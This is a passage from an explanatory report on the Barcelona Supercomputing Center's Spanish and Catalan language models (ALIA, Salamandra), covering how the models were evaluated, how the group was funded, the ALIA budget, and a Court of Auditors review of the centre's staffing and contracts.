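BSC warned that this base model could produce biased or unsafe text. In one test, the model read passages and answered questions about people from different social groups. It usually found the answer when the passage contained it, but did very badly when the passage left the answer open, and its guesses then leaned somewhat towards stereotypes.

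A version that follows instructions came out in December 2025, according to *El Gobierno da un nuevo impulso a ALIA* (2025), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation. The group trained it on example replies and on preference pairs, which are two replies to the same request with one marked as better. Training on these pairs makes the model more likely to produce the better reply. The group calls the result only "preliminary alignment with human preferences" in the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA 40b instruct*.

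In March 2026 more than 1,000 people took part in a public challenge to improve the model's behaviour, according to Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026). The latest release is version 2606, which probably dates from June 2026, judging by its number. Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) still describes the model as part of an experimental scientific project, meant for research and development. BSC told users of its test chat site, which ran the December version, not to rely on the answers for important decisions.

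The group has also had to write many of its own tests, because most existing ones are in English. Javier Aula-Blasco, Júlia Falcão, Susana Sotelo and colleagues published one of these, *VeritasQA*, in 2025. Language models learn from web text and can repeat its popular errors, so the test asks 353 questions inspired by common misconceptions. An older English test, TruthfulQA, did the same, but it was becoming outdated. The researchers left out anything tied to one country or a recent event so that the questions would work equally well in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and English. They tested 15 models. With only 353 questions, chance can move a score by about five percentage points, so VeritasQA is better at revealing large differences between models than at ranking similar ones.

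VeritasQA is also part of Salamandra's evaluation, alongside IberoBench, a collection of 62 tasks in the languages of Spain and Portugal. The team accepted only tests that people had written, translated or thoroughly revised. It also found that the software used to run a model can greatly affect its scores. Some models that scored 30 to 40 on a translation test scored between 10 and 20 when run with a different program. Scores from different laboratories are therefore hard to compare, even on the same test.

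### How outsiders judge the models

Softcatalà, a non-profit association, has promoted Catalan in computing since 1998. In *Models d'intel·ligència artificial en català per a usar en local*, which it updated in September 2026, it recommends the open models that work best in Catalan on people's own computers. For a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory, its first choice is Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B and its alternative is Google's Gemma 3 4B.

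Salamandra 7B would also fit on such a machine, since it takes up about 4 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, as is common. Softcatalà therefore preferred two foreign models to a local one of similar size, although BSC had built its model with Catalan in mind. The two recommended models are newer than those in the comparison above and seem to have overtaken Salamandra in one of the languages where it had been strongest. The recommendation can't be used to judge ALIA-40b, which would need about 20 gigabytes even when compressed.

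Few people seem to download ALIA-40b. Its Hugging Face page showed 334 downloads in a month in April 2026, while an earlier list, probably from early 2025, showed 1,840. The 2026 figure understates the model's use, since by then most people would have chosen the instruction-following version, and other sites also host copies.

The case for the models rests on their openness as well as their scores. Anyone may use and change them, including for profit, and the group has published the programs it used to train them. The researchers pointed out that the companies behind Llama, Gemma and Mistral release their models but do not fully disclose what text they trained on. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es, says in *First AI language models available in the four official languages* that users can download the datasets behind the ALIA models, which makes it easier to find out where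 the models fail.

That is only partly true of ALIA-40b. BSC lists its sources in detail, and many of them are public, but according to the model card, BSC will not release the training dataset. Researchers can therefore learn much more about ALIA-40b's training than about Gemma's, but they can't search the exact text to find where a particular error came from.

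## Who paid for the group, and how did its staff grow?

The Spanish government paid for the group's early work through Plan TL, its national plan for language technology. The European Union's recovery fund later became a major source of money, and the Catalan government paid for AINA. In August 2024 the ALIA programme brought BSC 8.4 million euros for language work. BSC budgeted about 2.1 million of this for itself and 5.6 million for four universities. The group almost certainly grew a great deal, but the best staff figures cover only BSC as a whole and its departments. The Life Sciences department, where the group worked, grew from 89 people in 2018 to 152 in 2021.

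### Plan TL

The government adopted Plan TL in October 2015 and announced a budget of 90 million euros. The plan covered natural language processing, machine translation and conversational systems. According to *Encargo*, BSC-CNS's page about one of the resulting projects, the government wanted more and better language resources, such as corpora. It also wanted companies to adopt research results and public administrations to drive demand by using the technology. It aimed to help Spanish firms expand abroad and to work with Latin America on open data.

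Plan TL paid for two lines of work at BSC, the health work and the general-language commission that led to MarIA. BSC's page on the general-language commission doesn't give its dates or price. The plan's announced budget doesn't show how much BSC received, because it isn't a record of spending and BSC was only one of the bodies that worked on the plan.

Spain's Court of Auditors examined BSC's finances in a report that appears in Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 7 de octubre de 2025* (2025). In 2021 BSC as a whole earned 8.3 million euros from services, across 81 projects. It also recorded 4.1 million euros of income from Spanish state grants for projects and running costs. Plan TL's payments were probably included in these two amounts, which also covered a great deal of unrelated work, so the language commissions can only have been a fraction of the total.

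### Commissions without a tender

The commissions were *encargos*, orders that a ministry can give to a public body without inviting competing bids. The older word is *encomienda*, and the title of BSC's page includes both. Spanish law allows these orders when a ministry controls the body so closely that giving it work is much like giving work to one of the ministry's own departments. Such a body is called a *medio propio*, or in-house provider.

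BSC's owners wrote this status into its statutes on 26 March 2018, 17 days after a new law on public contracts came into force. BSC took over the health work the following year, so the change probably made the commissions possible.

However, the Court of Auditors concluded that the new status had no real effect, because BSC did not meet one of the law's conditions, that more than 80% of an in-house provider's activity must be work for the bodies that control it. The Court did not show its calculation, but BSC's income suggests why it fell short. Between 2017 and 2021, 46% of that income came from the Spanish and Catalan governments and 40% from the European Union. The Court made the point in a footnote about BSC's status in general and did not mention the language commissions, so the footnote raises a doubt about their legal basis but doesn't settle the question.

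### From Plan TL to European recovery money

The national AI strategy of July 2020 included the language plan as one of its measures. The government then made the strategy part of Spain's recovery plan, which the European Union (EU) helped fund to rebuild the economy after the COVID-19 pandemic. Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 3 de junio de 2025* (2025), which contains the ALIA agreement, describes both steps. The aim of the language plan had hardly changed since 2015, but much of the money now came from the EU and was subject to EU deadlines.

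In 2022 the government added a programme for the "new economy of language". One project under it, TeresIA, is a public website for searching Spanish technical terms across many collections, with tools for spotting new words and drafting definitions. SEDIA, the state secretariat for digitalisation and AI, gave CSIC, Spain's national research council, 1.45 million euros for the project, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 2 de agosto de 2024* (2024). CSIC shared the work and the money with five partners, including BSC.

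ILENIA, another project of this period, linked AINA with similar efforts for Basque, Galician and Valencian. Its partners included the universities of the Basque Country, Santiago de Compostela and Alicante, which all later joined ALIA.

The Catalan government funded AINA separately with 12 million euros, nearly six times what BSC budgeted for itself in the ALIA agreement, although the two sums cover different periods. Catalan money was therefore a substantial part of the group's support, but the national programmes have had more attention.

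The legal form changed as well. For ALIA, SEDIA made a contribution to BSC, which then signed a cooperation agreement with the universities. The signatories stated that the agreement was not a contract, because nobody was selling a service and all of them were public bodies pursuing a common scientific aim. The rules for recovery money are a more likely reason for the new form than the doubt about in-house status, since SEDIA used the same arrangement with CSIC for TeresIA. The doubt is still a possible reason, because SEDIA authorised the money six months after the Court approved its audit.

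### The ALIA money, line by line

On 19 August 2024 SEDIA authorised a contribution of 8,430,605.74 euros to BSC for the language plan and for helping businesses use language technology. BSC and the four universities signed their agreement on 2 June 2025 and amended the budget in March 2026. The table shows the amended budget in euros, as published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 27 de marzo de 2026* (2026).

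| | BSC | Basque Country, Alicante and Jaén (each) | Santiago de Compostela | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,656,000 | 966,000 | 882,000 | 5,436,000 |
| Travel | 38,500 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 182,500 |
| Subcontracting | 180,000 | 400,000 | 484,000 | 1,864,000 |
| Communication | 182,100 | 0 | 0 | 182,100 |
| Total | 2,056,600 | 1,402,000 | 1,402,000 | 7,664,600 |

BSC coordinated the project but kept only 27% of this budget, and each university received the same amount. BSC planned to spend four fifths of its share on staff.

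The last column is the sum of the other figures, because two totals in the published table are wrong. The table gives a staff total of 4.8 million euros, although the five amounts add up to 5,436,000, and its subcontracting total is also too low. These totals are probably left over from the earlier version, which had a separate line for indirect staff costs, meaning a share of general expenses. SEDIA refused to accept indirect costs, so the partners moved the money into other lines, mostly staff. The figures are consistent with an old line of 720,000 euros, or 15% of staff costs. In that case, BSC's original staff budget would have been 1.44 million, and the increase to 1.656 million would have been relabelled indirect costs rather than money to hire more people.

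In 2021, BSC spent about 40,000 euros per employee on wages and social security. At that rate, 1.656 million euros could have paid about 41 people for a year, which is roughly how long the joint work lasted. Pay has risen since 2021, so 30 to 40 people is a more realistic estimate. BSC may have used the money for people who already worked there, or spread it over a larger group who spent part of their time on ALIA.

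The partners mostly divided the work by language. The Basque Country took Basque, Santiago took Galician and Alicante took Valencian, while BSC covered Spanish and Catalan. Jaén was responsible for compiling the preference data in all the languages. The universities also collected texts on particular subjects, such as tourism at Alicante and health at Jaén, and adapted smaller models to them. BSC was to use its partners' recordings to train a shared speech model on MareNostrum 5.

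The agreement accounts for all but 766,006 euros of SEDIA's contribution. The task numbers skip 1.2, 1.4 and 2.1, among others, so BSC probably did some tasks alone and may have paid for them with the remaining money.

These sums are well short of ALIA's whole cost. The budget has no line for computing time, although the largest model needed a great deal of it. SEDIA also authorised a second contribution on 17 December 2024. According to Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 18 de mayo de 2026* (2026), it totalled 40,369,050.15 euros for supercomputing, the language plan and support for businesses. Of this, 11.85 million was for teams that help companies use AI, which left about 28.5 million for supercomputing and the language plan. The language group's share was probably much smaller, since supercomputers are expensive.

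### The end of the recovery money

The partners originally had until the end of March 2026 to finish. The European Commission had asked governments to keep only recovery projects they could be sure of completing before 31 August 2026, and Spain revised its plan accordingly. On 9 March SEDIA moved the ALIA deadline to 30 June. The partners signed their extension on 25 March, less than a week before the original agreement ran out. SEDIA had authorised the work almost two years before the final deadline, but the first agreement was signed late, so the universities had only about a year to do it.

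It is unclear what replaced this money. BSC was still advertising for team leaders to start after the June deadline, which suggests it had or expected other funds. The second contribution could have helped for a time, but it too came from the recovery plan.

### How the staff grew

BSC's founding agreement of 2005 provided for 119 staff. By the end of 2021, BSC had 756, according to the Court of Auditors. Its spending on personnel more than doubled, from 14.3 million euros in 2015 to 31.2 million in 2021. The Court attributed the growth largely to contracts that BSC charged to outside projects, especially those with Spanish state funding.

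The table shows where people worked at the end of 2018 and of 2021.

| Department | 2018 | 2021 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life Sciences | 89 | 152 | 71% |
| Earth Sciences | 62 | 104 | 68% |
| Computer Sciences | 220 | 265 | 20% |
| Computer applications in science and engineering | 90 | 108 | 20% |
| Operations | 33 | 43 | 30% |
| Directors and management | 68 | 84 | 24% |
| Whole centre | 562 | 756 | 35% |

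The Life Sciences department grew fastest, adding 63 people. In the same years, its Text Mining Unit took over the health work and built MarIA, so the unit probably accounted for some of that growth. But the department also had biology groups, and it received most of the 82 research fellowships that BSC held in 2021, so the unit almost certainly accounted for only part of the increase.

The evidence for the group's own growth is indirect. The MarIA paper's author list, job adverts from about 2023 and the group's five teams in 2025 all suggest growth, but none gives a headcount for any year. Staff numbers are hard to establish partly because of BSC's record-keeping. The Court found that BSC had never drawn up the official list of posts that Spanish law requires, and that its public staff directory was no substitute.

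The link between funding and hiring is plausible for the same reason. BSC began many more nationally funded research projects in 2022, and ILENIA dates from that period. But those figures cover all four research departments, so they can't show how many people the language programmes paid for.

### Temporary contracts and the Court of Auditors

The Court approved its report on 29 February 2024. The report covers the whole centre from 2015 to 2022, with the closest checks on 2018 and 2021. In both of those years, 82% of the centre's staff had temporary contracts. The number of permanent employees rose from 55 to 99, and the number of temporary employees from 462 to 625.

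Many people stayed for years on one short contract after another. Of the 448 contracts that BSC signed in 2021, 240 went to people who already worked there. In a sample of 93 personnel files, the Court found 33 people who had held at least two contracts or grants in a row, including one who had held six. It also found that BSC used temporary contracts for permanent needs such as management and support, to get around limits on its permanent staff.

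BSC replied that the successive contracts were for different research projects. That is a reasonable explanation for a centre funded this way, since each grant has its own end date, as the ALIA money did. But it doesn't explain every case, because the Court described people whose duties stayed almost the same when a new contract changed the source of funding.

The 82% figure is also out of date. A 2022 law created a permanent contract for scientific and technical work, and that year BSC moved 69 temporary employees onto it and signed another 295 such contracts. The share of temporary staff must have fallen considerably, although a permanent contract doesn't guarantee that a group will have money for its next project.

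The Court also found that BSC's statutes gave it only one purpose, to equip and run its supercomputing facilities, yet 83% of its staff worked in research departments and 6% in the department that ran the machines. Read literally, the statutes didn't cover building language models. The Court didn't object to the research, and recommended changing the statutes to match what BSC did. It praised BSC's success in winning outside money, judged its overall control of projects to be adequate, and found no case in which BSC had to return a grant because of poor management.

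A joint committee of the Spanish parliament scheduled the Court's president to discuss the audit on 24 June 2025 (Cortes Generales, 2025). On 7 October the committee declined to endorse the report's content and conclusions, and said it disagreed with the Court's account of the facts. It gave no detailed reasons.

Yet the same resolution repeated many of the Court's recommendations. The committee told BSC to work out how many staff it needs, adopt a formal staffing plan and stop misusing temporary contracts. It also called for a clear standard for filling vacancies, using much harsher language than the Court had. The Court had criticised how BSC selected student trainees and staff on assignment from the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, but found that the employment contracts it checked generally followed the rules. By then, BSC had begun to correct some of the problems and promised a plan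 for the rest.
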